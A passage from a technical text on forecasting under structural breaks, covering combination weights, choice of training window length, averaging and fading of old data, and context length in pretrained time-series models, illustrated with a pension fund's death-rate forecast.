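| Rises from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.6) | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Falls for one forecast, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.1) | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A fixed correction of one half beat the estimated fraction in all three cases, because the estimate still reflected the old regime. In the first case, where errors had stopped persisting, both corrections made the forecasts worse, especially in the first twelve periods.

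These breaks changed how errors persist but not the level of the series. The correction would probably work better after a break in the level. Suppose the errors are otherwise independent with a standard deviation of 1, and after the break every forecast is too low by $b$. Adding half the latest error halves the bias but raises the variance from 1 to 1.25, so it helps if $b$ is above about 0.58. After a one-off shock, the correction hurts because it carries half of the shock into the next forecast. When Liu and Vasnev included the pandemic quarters, the correction raised the typical error for unemployment by 16%.

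### When learned weights are worth the trouble

The number of past forecasts matters most, but a raw count can overstate how much information they provide. The pension fund might pool the 41 ages from 50 to 90 to get 410 one-year validation errors in ten years. But a bad winter raises deaths at most ages at once. If the combined forecast's errors and the differences between the models' forecasts each have a correlation of 0.9 across ages, the 41 ages provide about as much information about the best weight as 1.2 independent ones. The ten years then provide only about as much information as twelve independent forecasts.

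If the models differ a lot in accuracy, a short record may be enough to estimate weights, but dropping the bad models and weighting the rest equally may be enough too. Wang and colleagues describe a two-step screen that removes models that do worse than a naïve benchmark, then removes one from any pair whose errors are highly correlated. The second step matters because an equal average depends on which models are included. With four variants of one mortality model and one different model, the four variants together get 80% of the weight. Screening also uses past data, but only to make a few yes-or-no decisions instead of estimating exact weights.

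Stability is the hardest of these to judge. Suppose a forecaster in the two-model example has learned the best weight of 0.73 exactly, and a break then swaps the models, making the second the better one. The learned combination's error variance rises to 1.066, while the simple average's stays at 0.9925. This loss of 0.0735 is three times the gain from the learned weight before the break, so even a perfectly estimated weight is worthwhile only if the chance of such a swap is below one in four. Estimation error lowers that threshold. With 40 past forecasts the threshold is zero, so learning the weight brings no gain even if a swap is impossible.

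## How the length of the training window changes forecast error

A structural break can make not only the weights but also the models obsolete, because the forecaster estimates the models' constants from past years.

The argument for using the whole history is that more data makes estimates steadier. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations, so a drift estimated from forty yearly changes is half as noisy as one estimated from ten. The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* gives the general rule that a model needs more data when it has more parameters or the series is noisier, and finds no justification for the popular minimum of thirty observations.

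The argument for using only recent data is that a different process generated the older data. The difference need not come from a dramatic break. *Forecasting very long time series*, from the same textbook, points out that real data never come from the forecaster's model. The model is often a good enough approximation for up to about 200 observations, but with many more the mismatch becomes noticeable. Short windows are customary in finance. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* lists 250 or 500 trading days for risk forecasts and five or ten years for choosing portfolios, and calls such choices typically ad hoc.

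Both arguments concern estimation error, which is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. Including older data lowers the variance and can raise the bias.

### One shift in the mean

Suppose the observations in a series vary independently around a mean, with noise variance $s^2$, and the mean shifted by $d$ at a known date. A forecaster has $n$ observations from after the shift, keeps $m$ from before it, and forecasts the next value as the average of all $n+m$.

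The older points make up a share $m/(n+m)$ of the window, and each is off by $d$ on average, so the forecast has a bias of size $d\,m/(n+m)$. Averaging $n+m$ independent observations leaves a variance of $s^2/(n+m)$. The next value also has its own noise, $s^2$, which no choice of window can reduce. On top of that, the window adds

$$\text{added error} = d^2\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{s^2}{n+m}$$

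The table uses $s = 1$, ten observations after the shift and fifty before it:

| Size of shift $d$ | Added error, recent 10 only | Best number of older points | Added error with that number | Added error, all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 50 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 12 or 13 | 0.072 | 0.079 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 2 or 3 | 0.090 | 0.190 |
| 1.0 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.711 |

Compared with training on recent data alone, training on all the data cuts the added error to about a quarter when the shift is 0.1, but nearly doubles it when the shift is 0.5.

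To find the best window, write $q$ for the older points' share, $m/(n+m)$. The window then has $n/(1-q)$ points, and the added error is $d^2q^2 + s^2(1-q)/n$. Its slope is zero at

$$q^* = \frac{s^2}{2nd^2}$$

For $d = 0.5$ this gives a share of 0.2, or two to three older points alongside the ten recent ones. If $q^*$ exceeds the share that all the older data would make up, here 50/60, the forecaster should use all the data.

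A forecaster who will only consider the two extremes can compare them directly. The whole history beats the recent data alone when

$$d < s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

which is about 0.35 in the example. The right-hand side is also the standard error of the estimated shift, meaning the difference between the average after the break and the average before it. So the whole history wins whenever the true shift is smaller than one standard error of the forecaster's estimate of it, and shifts that small are hard to tell from noise. The threshold falls as data accumulate. With 250 observations on each side of the break, as in the earlier finance example, it is only 0.09 noise standard deviations.

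### The value of data from before the break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that keeping some data from before a known break is often more accurate than discarding all of it, which was the usual advice. Their result covers regressions whose predictors are unrelated to the errors at every date, and a shift in the mean is the simplest case. In that case, adding one point from before the break to ten recent ones reduces the error if the shift is below about 1.05 noise standard deviations, because one point in eleven adds little bias.

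They found that the best share of older data is larger when the shift is smaller and when fewer observations have arrived since the break, as the formula for $q^*$ also shows. The best share is also larger if the series became noisier at the break, because the older observations are then more precise than the new ones. For example, if the noise standard deviation was 0.5 before the break and 1 after it, then for $d = 0.5$ the best share rises from 0.20 to 0.27, and keeping four older points lowers the added error from 0.100 to 0.077. If the old noise variance was twice the new one, it is best to keep no older points.

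The gain from a partial window is usually small. The best mix lowers the added error by a fraction $q^*/2$, which is 10% for $d = 0.5$. The expected squared error, which includes the noise in the next value, falls by less than 1%, from 1.100 to 1.090. The forecaster also needs to know $d$ to find the best mix.

Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations show how hard the gain is to obtain. They forecast a variable from its own previous value and one other variable, in series of 100 or 200 observations with a break a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. One method was given the break date, estimated the size of the break and worked out the best share of older data to use. In all thirty settings where a coefficient changed, it did no better than dropping all data from before the break. These breaks were large. When the coefficient on the previous value fell from 0.9 to 0.7 halfway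 through 100 observations, dropping the older half lowered the mean squared error by 40% compared with using everything.

Dropping older data made forecasts worse when only the noise level changed. When the noise standard deviation rose from 1 to 4, fitting only on the data after the break raised the mean squared error by 6% for a break halfway through 100 observations, and by 17% for a break after 75. The older data were still useful because the coefficients had not changed, and they were much less noisy.

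In practice the forecaster also has to estimate the break date. An estimate that is too early lets in data from the old regime, and one that is too late discards useful data. Both errors weaken the case for modelling the break. *Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?* (2017), Andreas Pick's summary of work with Tom Boot, reports that a break has to be very large before modelling it improves forecasts. The published paper, *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2020), found that breaks large enough to matter for forecasting are much rarer in macroeconomic series than standard tests suggest.

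A comparison on real data supports the same conclusion. Hirano and Wright (2018), in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*, used autoregressions to forecast 210 quarterly American series one quarter ahead. Eight ways of choosing a shorter window gave average errors between 0.5% lower and 3.7% higher than using the whole history. This is good evidence for using all the data by default with small models and short horizons. However, the series had been transformed to make them stationary, which removes most of the trends that matter to the pension fund.

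### More parameters

A model with more parameters has a larger variance. With $p$ parameters, the variance part of the added error is roughly $p\,s^2/(n+m)$, and the best share of older data is $p$ times as large as with one parameter.

Suppose the break shifts the forecast by 0.5, as before, but the model has four parameters. Fitting on the ten recent points now adds an error of 0.400, and fitting on all sixty adds 0.240. With one parameter, the recent points gave the smaller error, 0.100 against 0.190. Fitting on all sixty points is now better for any shift below 0.69, compared with 0.35 for one parameter. The mortality models that actuaries use have more parameters than the drift model, so they can benefit more from a long history.

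This holds if the break stays the same size as the model grows. If each additional parameter also changes over time, it adds its own bias, and there is no longer a reason to use a longer window. The number of parameters multiplies only the variance in Hirano and Wright's formula for a single break, but it multiplies both the variance and the bias term in their formula for slow drift, where every parameter changes over time. The best window under slow drift is therefore the same for one parameter as for ten.

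### The pension fund's ten-year forecast

The drift model estimates the mean yearly change in the death rate. The rate fell by an average of 0.1 a year through 1998 and 0.04 a year after that, so a forecaster in 2008 has nineteen yearly changes from before the apparent slowdown and ten from after it. The yearly noise is again 0.16.

An error in the drift accumulates with the horizon. If the estimate is off by 0.02 a year, the ten-year forecast is off by 0.2. The squared error this adds is 100 times larger at ten years than at one, while the variance from yearly noise is only ten times larger. The squared bias and variance of the drift estimate contribute to forecast error in the same proportion at every horizon, so the best window doesn't depend on the horizon, but a poor window adds much more squared error at ten years than at one.

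The estimated slowdown is 0.06, and its standard error is also about 0.06. A true slowdown of zero and one of 0.12 are both consistent with the data:

| True change in the drift | Added squared error at ten years, last 10 changes | All 29 changes | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.256 | 0.088 | 0.088 (all 19 older changes) |
| 0.06 | 0.256 | 0.243 | 0.211 (5 or 6 older changes) |
| 0.12 | 0.256 | 0.706 | 0.245 (1 older change) |

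The short window almost triples the added error if there was no break, and the long window almost triples it if the slowdown was 0.12. If the slowdown was 0.06, the two windows are nearly tied. To choose well, the fund would have needed to know the true slowdown, which it could not have learned from the data in 2008.

### Slow drift

A mean can also move a little at every step instead of jumping once. Hirano and Wright model this movement as a random walk. The average over a window then lags behind the latest mean. The variance of that gap is a third of the variance of the mean's total change over the window, so the expected squared bias grows in proportion to the window's length.

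Let $w$ be the share of the sample that the forecaster uses, counting back from the end. For a model with one parameter, the added error is proportional to

$$\frac{\mu^2 w}{3} + \frac{1}{w}$$

Errors here are multiples of the error that the full sample would give if the mean never moved. The number $\mu$ is the mean's typical movement from start to finish, divided by the standard error of the full-sample average. In a series of 100 observations with a noise standard deviation of 1, that standard error is 0.1, so $\mu = 5$ means that the mean typically moves by 0.5 in all, or 0.05 per step.

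The best share is $w^* = \sqrt{3}/\mu$, capped at 1:

| $\mu$ | Best share of the sample | Added error with the best share | Added error with all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 11.5 | 34.3 |

The best training window is the whole series if $\mu$ is below about 1.7. Above that, the best number of observations is $\sqrt{3}$ times the noise standard deviation divided by the typical step. With a noise standard deviation of 1 and steps of 0.05, it is 35 observations, whether the series has 100 values or 10,000.

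If the pension fund's drift changes randomly by about 0.01 a year, against yearly noise of 0.16, the best window is 28 years. With steps of 0.02 it is 14 years. The two cases are hard to tell apart with forty years of data, but under this model a window twice or half the best length raises the added error only 25% above its minimum. Window length matters much more after a single large break. In the earlier example with a shift of 1, halving the ten-point window doubles the added error, while using all sixty points makes it seven times as large. Hirano and Wright note that choosing too short a window and choosing too long a window do not increase error equally, and that the size of the break determines which is worse.

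Steady change in one direction calls for a shorter window than random wandering because the steps never cancel. If the mean rises by $g$ every period, the average of the last $R$ values lags by about $gR/2$. The added error is then $g^2R^2/4 + s^2/R$, which is smallest when $R^3 = 2s^2/g^2$. With $s = 1$ and $g = 0.02$, the best window is about 17 observations, compared with 87 for random steps of the same typical size. A forecaster can avoid the lag by putting the trend into the model, as the drift model does for the death rate, and the formula then applies to slow changes in the trend itself.

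Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, derives the same trade-off for regressions whose coefficients change smoothly. With a window of $R$ periods from a sample of $T$, the estimation error is of order $1/\sqrt{R} + R/T$. The paper's models predict from factors, a few indexes that summarize many series, and estimating them adds a further error that also depends on the window. Many mortality models likewise estimate a yearly index from death rates at many ages, so window length probably affects their error in a similar way.

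### Context length in pretrained forecasting models

Developers now train large neural networks on huge collections of series and release them as ready-made forecasters, often called time-series foundation models. The user supplies the recent values of a new series, called the context, and the network forecasts the next ones without being refitted. Context length has a similar role to training window length, since a longer context gives more information about the series but includes older values.

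In *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?*, Butera, De Felice and colleagues (2026) split forecasting into identifying the process that generated the series and predicting the next value given that process. The smallest achievable error is then the noise variance plus a term for the remaining uncertainty about the process, which shrinks as the context grows, much as $s^2/(n+m)$ does. They prove that even if each value depends only on the previous $P$ values, a model shared across many series generally needs more than $P$ values of context to reach this minimum error.

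They tested this on 1,000 simulated series in which each value depended on the previous two. Networks trained on a single series came close to the lowest possible error with a context of two values, while a network shared by all the series needed a much longer one. The shared network also came close when it was given the last two values and a separate stretch of 46 older values from the same series. They also gave two pretrained models, Moirai 2 and Timer-XL, the latest 24 values and an older stretch that ended two weeks earlier. On most of the four real datasets, lengthening the older stretch helped about as much as lengthening an ordinary unbroken context. The older values were therefore useful mainly as examples of how the series behaves.

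Models that Butera and colleagues trained from scratch on a single field, such as traffic or energy, needed much shorter contexts than pretrained models, which have to handle many more kinds of series. The theory assumes that the process never changes, so its error formula includes variance but not bias from old data.

This bias appears in a test in *t0* (2026), which introduces a pretrained model of that name. The test cut every context in twelve forecasting tasks to its latest 64, 128 and so on up to 8,192 values. With at least 1,024 values, accuracy was within 5% of the full-context level. With only 64, the error rose by 42% on hourly series but by 3.7% on daily and less frequent ones, because 64 daily values cover several weekly cycles while 64 hourly values cover fewer than three days. On a series of Covid-19 deaths, however, the model forecast 22% better from the last 64 values than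 from all 182. The paper's explanation is that data from the early months of the pandemic misled the model more than it helped. Forecasts on three other tasks improved by 1% to 2% with a shorter context.

Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, varied the context for six pretrained models on three series. The table shows some of their results as percentage errors, with the horizon fixed for each series:

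| Series | Method | Shortest context | Longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per second at a Romanian junction | TimesFM (pretrained) | 36% (180 values) | 22.5% (2,460 values) |
| Hourly electricity load in Poland | Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 6.7% (120 values) | 4.4% (624 values) |
| Daily price of an S&P 500 fund | TiRex (pretrained) | 1.40% (25 values) | 1.26% (509 values) |
| Daily price of an S&P 500 fund | Average of the context | 2.50% (25 values) | 14.83% (509 values) |

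The last two rows use the same price series. The simple average got much worse with more history because the price trends upwards, so older prices pull the forecast further below the current price. The pretrained model improved slightly with the same extra data. It doesn't weight all past values equally, so a long context doesn't necessarily bias its forecast the way a long window biases a simple average.

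On the traffic series, TimesFM's error fell to 21% with an input of 1,260 values, then rose to 22.5%. Michael and colleagues suggest that too much history can add noise, but the increase is small and comes from a single two-hour recording. The error of PatchTST, which they trained on the series itself, rose from 31.5% to 52% as its input grew, which they attribute to overfitting. As described above, a longer input gave the network more parameters to estimate from little training data.

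Unlike a conventional training window, a pretrained model's context is also limited by the lengths the model was trained on. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that forecasts of building occupancy improved with contexts of up to 480 values, or five working days. With 1,920 values, TimesFM's error was very high. Its developers had trained that version on contexts of at most 512 values, so the failure isn't evidence about whether the older data were relevant. The best length varies even within the trained range. In *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), TimesFM's error mostly fell as the context grew from 32 to 1,024 values, but on one of the datasets it was lowest at 256.

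These tests give the pension fund little guidance. The *t0* context test used series recorded at intervals from fifteen minutes to a month, and its shortest context, 64 values, is longer than the fund's whole history of forty annual death rates.

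## Choosing, averaging or fading the training window

The best training window depends on when the process changed and by how much, and in practice the forecaster knows neither. Forecasters usually estimate a single start date, average the forecasts from several windows, or keep all the data and give older values less weight.

### Estimating a single start date

A forecaster can choose a start date by finding the split that best fits the past data. For every candidate date, the forecaster fits the model separately to the data before and after it and adds up the squared errors of both fits. The estimated break is the date with the smallest total, which Casini and Perron describe as the standard least-squares method. For example, suppose the model is a constant mean and the series is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 3, 2, 3. Splitting after the fifth value gives a total of 1.87, compared with 3.75 after the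 fourth and 6.5 after the sixth. The forecast is then the average of the last three values, 2.67, instead of the overall average, 1.38.

This method always finds a split, even in a series that never changed. In simulations by Hirano and Wright with 100 independent values and no break, training only on data after the estimated break added more than five times as much error as training on the whole history. They also tested an established method that estimates the number of breaks, which can be zero, by penalizing each extra break. It added 1.4 times as much error as training on the whole history.

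A second method, the trade-off method, puts the estimated date and size of the break into the error formula for a single shift and uses the window that minimizes the error. Its weakness is that the window depends on a poorly estimated break size. In the death-rate example, the estimated slowdown is no bigger than its standard error, so the formula's answer of five or six older changes could easily have been one or all nineteen.

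Validation can choose the training window without estimating the break. The forecaster reserves the end of the series, say the last ten of 100 values. For each candidate start date, they forecast each reserved value using the data from that date up to just before the value, and add up the squared errors. They choose the start date with the lowest total and make the final forecast from all the data since that date, including the reserved values.

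The total squared error is noisy because the reserved stretch is short. Suppose one window's forecasts are right on average and another's are off by half a noise standard deviation. Over ten reserved values, the biased window's total is higher by 2.5 noise variances on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of 3.2. The biased window has the lower total about 21% of the time, and reducing this to 5% would take about 43 reserved values. Validation also can't respond properly to a very recent break, because every candidate window has to start before the reserved stretch.

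Hirano and Wright therefore propose a method that uses the whole set of validation totals instead of only the lowest. They call it Laplace cross-validation. If $C(h)$ is the total squared error for start date $h$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance, the chosen start date is

$$\hat h = \frac{\sum_h h\,L(h)}{\sum_h L(h)}, \qquad L(h) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{C(h)}{2\hat\sigma^2}\right)$$

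With normally distributed errors, these are pseudo-BMA weights applied to start dates instead of models. They average the start dates, so the result is still a single window. Suppose the candidate start dates are the 10th, 40th and 70th of 100 values, with totals of 11, 10.5 and 10 noise variances. Ordinary validation picks the 70th. The Laplace weights are 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42, which give an average start date of 45. Averaging protects against choosing a start date that scored best by luck, but if the series did break at 70, the window contains 25 values from the old regime.

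### How the methods compare

Hirano and Wright calculated the added error of each method for large samples, reserving the last tenth of the series for validation. In the table, 1 is the error that the whole history would add if nothing had changed. The single break is a shift of one noise standard deviation in a series of 100 values. The drift rows use the same slow random movement as the earlier table, with a typical total of $\mu$ standard errors. In the last two rows, breaks of random size occur at random dates. The "whole history" and "best fixed window" columns follow from the error formulas, and the "best fixed window" column assumes that the forecaster knows how the process changes.

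| Process | Whole history | Best fixed window | Estimated break date | Trade-off | Validation | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a quarter of the way through | 7.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| Break halfway through | 26 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Break three-quarters through | 57 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 16.9 |
| Slow drift, $\mu = 1$ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
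| Slow drift, $\mu = 5$ | 9.3 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Slow drift, $\mu = 10$ | 34 | 11.5 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 15.4 |
| One random break on average | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Two random breaks on average | 7.0 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

Estimating the break date works well when there is one large break, as the method assumes. The trade-off method is slightly better in every row. Under weak drift, all four methods do worse than using the whole history. Ordinary validation is the best of the four only under the strongest drift.

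The Laplace average does best in most of the rows without a single break. With random breaks it even beats the best fixed window, because it adapts to each series. It does worst after a late break, when its error is two and a half times that of the estimated break date. Averaging start dates moves the chosen start towards the middle of the sample, and after a large break, starting too early raises the error much more than starting too late. Hirano and Wright conclude that the method has attractive properties overall, but forecasters most need help after a late break.

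The gains mostly disappear on real data. In their test on 210 American economic series, the Laplace average did best and using a single estimated break date did worst, but no method did much better than using the whole history. Estimating the number of breaks from the data gave zero for 68% of the series, and the average error was practically the same as with the whole history.

The Laplace average did better at forecasting inflation from unemployment and past inflation, a relationship that economists widely believe has changed. Four quarters ahead, the typical error for overall consumer prices was 1.41 percentage points with the Laplace average, 1.54 with ordinary validation and 1.61 with a single estimated break. One quarter ahead, the Laplace average was about as accurate as a method that let the data choose the number of breaks.

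### Averaging forecasts from several windows

The forecaster can avoid choosing a start date by fitting the same model to many windows that all end at the latest observation and averaging the forecasts. In the death-rate example, assuming the decline was even before 1998, windows of the latest 10, 20 and 29 yearly changes give drifts of −0.040, −0.070 and −0.079. The average drift is −0.063, which gives a forecast from 2008 of 9.97 for 2018, compared with 10.2 from the shortest window and 9.81 from the longest.

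The latest ten changes are in all three windows, so they carry 61% of the total weight. The next ten carry 28% and the oldest nine carry 10%. Averaging over windows therefore fades old data in steps, and it doesn't require estimating a break.

In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (2011), Pesaran and Pick proved that after a single shift in the mean, the average forecast is less biased than a forecast from the longest window. They also worked out the average forecast's exact error. The table below uses their results for 100 values with a shift ten values before the end, and windows of every length from 2 to 100. The expected squared errors are in units of the noise variance and include the noise in the next value, so the minimum is 1. To estimate the break date, they used a standard sequential test that searched for up to three breaks and kept only statistically significant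 ones.

| Shift, in noise standard deviations | Whole history | Average over windows | After the estimated break | After the true break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.10 |

For the two smallest shifts, estimating the break date was worse than ignoring the break. False alarms probably explain much of this, since the test could leave as few as five values for fitting. When there is no shift, averaging raises expected squared error by only about 1%. It does worse after a large break, because the long windows keep pulling the forecast towards the old mean. After a shift of 1, estimating the date is clearly better than averaging.

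Pesaran and Pick then forecast weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures, one week ahead, with data up to November 2008. Averaging over windows had a typical error about 3% lower than training on data after the last estimated break, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of the 20 series. Compared with a plain expanding window, averaging had an error only 0.2% lower and was not significantly better for any series. The result is stronger evidence against dating breaks in noisy returns than for averaging over windows.

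Averaging can also use only two windows. Clark and McCracken, in *Improving forecast accuracy by combining recursive and rolling forecasts*, derive weights for combining forecasts from an expanding window and a rolling window. The weights depend on the data and change over time. In simulations and several real examples, the combined forecasts were often more accurate than those from the expanding window alone and those from a rolling window of fixed length.

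The earlier example with ten values after a shift and fifty before it shows why. Suppose the forecaster expects a shift of 0.5 noise standard deviations. The best weights are then 0.32 on the average of all sixty values and 0.68 on the average of the latest ten. The table gives the added error if this expectation is right, and if it is wrong:

| True shift | Latest 10 only | All 60 | Combination |
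|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.711 | 0.128 |

At a shift of 0.5, the combination also beats the best single window, which adds an error of 0.090. A single window either gives an old value full weight or drops it, while the combination uses all fifty old values at a low weight.

With enough past forecasts, a forecaster can also learn the weights on the windows. *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting* (Drobac, Brégère and colleagues, 2026) forecasts French electricity demand two days ahead. It combines six versions of a model, with windows of between 2 and 168 days, and updates the weights as each new outcome arrives. The updating method guarantees that, in the long run, the combination does about as well as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. From January 2024 to June 2026,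 the combination's typical error was 7% lower than that of the best single window for each half-hour, also chosen in hindsight.

These windows determine how much recent demand and temperature data describe current conditions, not how many years of data the model is trained on, so this is indirect evidence about training windows. In a more general check, Drobac and colleagues replaced the detailed window summaries with simple inputs. The errors of the different versions then had an average correlation of 0.99, and combining them gained only about 1%. Averaging over windows helps only when changing the window changes the forecast errors.

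### Fading old data

Exponential fading gives the latest observation a weight of 1, the one before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The forecaster then fits the model with these weights. For a simple mean, the forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+1} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,T-j}\,y_j$$

For a long series, this average is about as noisy as a plain average of the latest 39 values when $\gamma = 0.95$, or the latest 199 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Pesaran and Pick point out that more data don't remove this noise, because the extra old values have almost no weight.

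The result therefore depends heavily on $\gamma$. For 100 values with a shift of one noise standard deviation ten values before the end, as in the averaging table, the expected squared error is 1.38 with $\gamma = 0.95$, 1.73 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1.48 with averaging over windows. Without a shift, the errors for the two rates are 1.026 and 1.011, respectively. Pesaran and Pick also found that the faster rate was better than averaging for large shifts and worse for small ones.

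One way to set the rate is to model how quickly the process changes. If the mean moves by a random step each period, the best rate is roughly

$$\gamma \approx 1 - \frac{\text{typical step}}{\text{noise standard deviation}}$$

For the pension fund, with yearly noise of 0.16, the fading rate is about 0.94 if the drift changes by 0.01 a year and about 0.88 if it changes by 0.02. A yearly change from twenty years before the latest one gets about 29% of the latest one's weight at the first rate and about 8% at the second. When the drift moves this way, the best fading rate adds about 13% less error than the best window, because the value of an observation declines gradually with age.

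The forecaster can estimate the size of the steps by maximum likelihood, which finds the size that makes the observed series most probable. The forecaster can also choose a fading rate by validation, in the same way as a start date. According to *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price studied in 2013 how to choose the best rate of fading. Hirano and Wright, among others, found that validation often chooses no fading at all, even when the process is drifting. Their Laplace average over rates avoids this problem.

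The next table shows some of their simulations with series of 100 values, on the same scale as before. In the last row, the process doesn't change, but each error includes 70% of the previous one.

| Series | One estimated break | Estimated number of breaks | Laplace window | Fading, rate by maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Break three-quarters through | 4.7 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 8.2 |
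| Strong slow drift | 15.4 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 12.0 |
| No change, persistent errors | 4.7 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 15.2 |

Fading does best under slow drift and reasonably well after a late break, even though it assumes no sudden breaks. It fails when errors are correlated over time, probably because maximum likelihood treats a run of high errors as a rise in the mean and so discounts the past too quickly. More data make this worse, and with 200 values the added error in the last row doubles to 31. A forecaster should check the model's errors for correlation before using maximum likelihood to set the fading rate.

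After one sudden shift, the best weights are not smooth. Within each regime, every observation is equally informative, so the weights take one value before the shift and a higher value after it. With $m$ older values, $n$ newer ones, noise variance $s^2$ and a shift of $d$, the older values should have a total weight of

$$W = \frac{1/n}{d^2/s^2 + 1/m + 1/n}$$

In the example with fifty older values, ten newer ones and a shift of 0.5, $W$ is 0.27. Combining the two windows with weights of 0.32 and 0.68 gives the same total, so that combination is the best possible weighting for a known shift. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* notes that Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich proposed optimal weights for past observations in 2013. Like the trade-off method, the formula needs the date and size of the shift. However, the table for the two-window combination shows that a wrong guess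 about the size need not do much harm.

### A stability test for financial risk

Two papers from 2026 propose new rules for choosing a window. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* looks for the longest window that is consistent with the most recent data. At each date, the forecaster:

1. lists candidate window lengths and fits the model on each;
2. takes a candidate and scores it on the latest $i$ observations, where $i$ is the length of a shorter candidate;
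3. scores the model fitted on those $i$ observations in the same way;
4. rejects the longer window if its score is worse by more than a threshold;
5. repeats the comparison for every shorter candidate, and uses the longest window that passes all of them.

The threshold comes from the bootstrap, which imitates sampling noise by drawing from the data at random. The forecaster draws $i$ values with replacement from the latest $i$, refits the model, and records how much worse it scores on the original values than the original fit. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these differences over several hundred repeats. When successive values are related, the forecaster draws blocks of consecutive values instead.

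For a simple mean, the difference in score is the squared difference between the two averages, and the threshold is about $2.7s^2/i$. Suppose the mean of a 500-value series shifts after the 250th value. The test usually rejects the full window when the shift exceeds about 0.21 noise standard deviations. The short window is more accurate for shifts above 0.09, so for shifts between these two sizes the test usually keeps a window that is too long.

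In the death-rate example, the average change over all 29 years differs from the average over the latest ten by 0.039. The test would reject the longer window if the difference exceeded 0.083, which would require a slowdown of about 0.13, twice the estimate. If the process has not changed, each comparison has roughly a 10% chance of a false rejection. The chance of at least one false rejection across all the comparisons is higher, but the paper gives no exact figure.

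The paper tested the rule on value at risk, defined here as the loss that should be exceeded on only 5% of days. In simulations where the mean jumped once or twice, by two to four noise standard deviations each time, the rule's mean squared error was about one-third to two-thirds that of a rolling 250-day window. When the mean wandered slowly, a fixed 250-day window did about as well as the rule or slightly better.

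The paper also includes forecasts of daily risk for the S&P 500 share index. The table gives their average loss multiplied by 100, so lower is better. The older stability rule makes the same comparisons but sets the threshold with a formula instead of the bootstrap.

| Period | Bootstrap rule | Older stability rule | 250 days | 750 days | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 – October 2025 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
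| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| Covid-19 crisis | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 tariff episode | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

Compared with a 250-day window, the gain was 4% over the whole period and 11% in the financial crisis. In the tariff episode, a fixed 750-day window did slightly better than either rule. These results come from daily data, which add about twenty observations a month.

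### A rolling window for factor models

Djogbenou proposes a rule for regressions that predict from factors, the indexes that summarize many series. The ideal window would give the forecast closest to the one that the true current coefficients would produce. Those coefficients are unknown, so the rule replaces them with estimates from a longer pilot window. The steps are:

1. Choose the pilot window by validation and estimate the factors from it.
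2. Regress each of the many series on the factors, and on the factors multiplied by the time remaining until the forecast origin. This lets each series' relationship with the factors change in a straight line, and gives its value at the origin.
3. Use these relationships to re-estimate the latest value of the factors.
4. Regress the target on the factors in the same way to get its coefficients at the origin, and make a pilot forecast.
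5. For each candidate rolling window, estimate the factors and coefficients afresh, make a forecast, and square its distance from the pilot forecast.
6. Use the window with the smallest squared distance.

For a simple mean, this amounts to fitting a straight line through the pilot window and choosing the rolling window whose average is closest to the line's final value. Suppose the death rate changed by exactly −0.1 a year until 1998 and by −0.04 after that. A line through all 29 changes ends at −0.04, so the rule chooses the latest ten years. But if the yearly changes have noise with a standard deviation of 0.16, the line's final value has a standard error of 0.058 and the ten-year average has one of 0.051, so the pilot estimate is about as uncertain as the short-window average it is used to assess.

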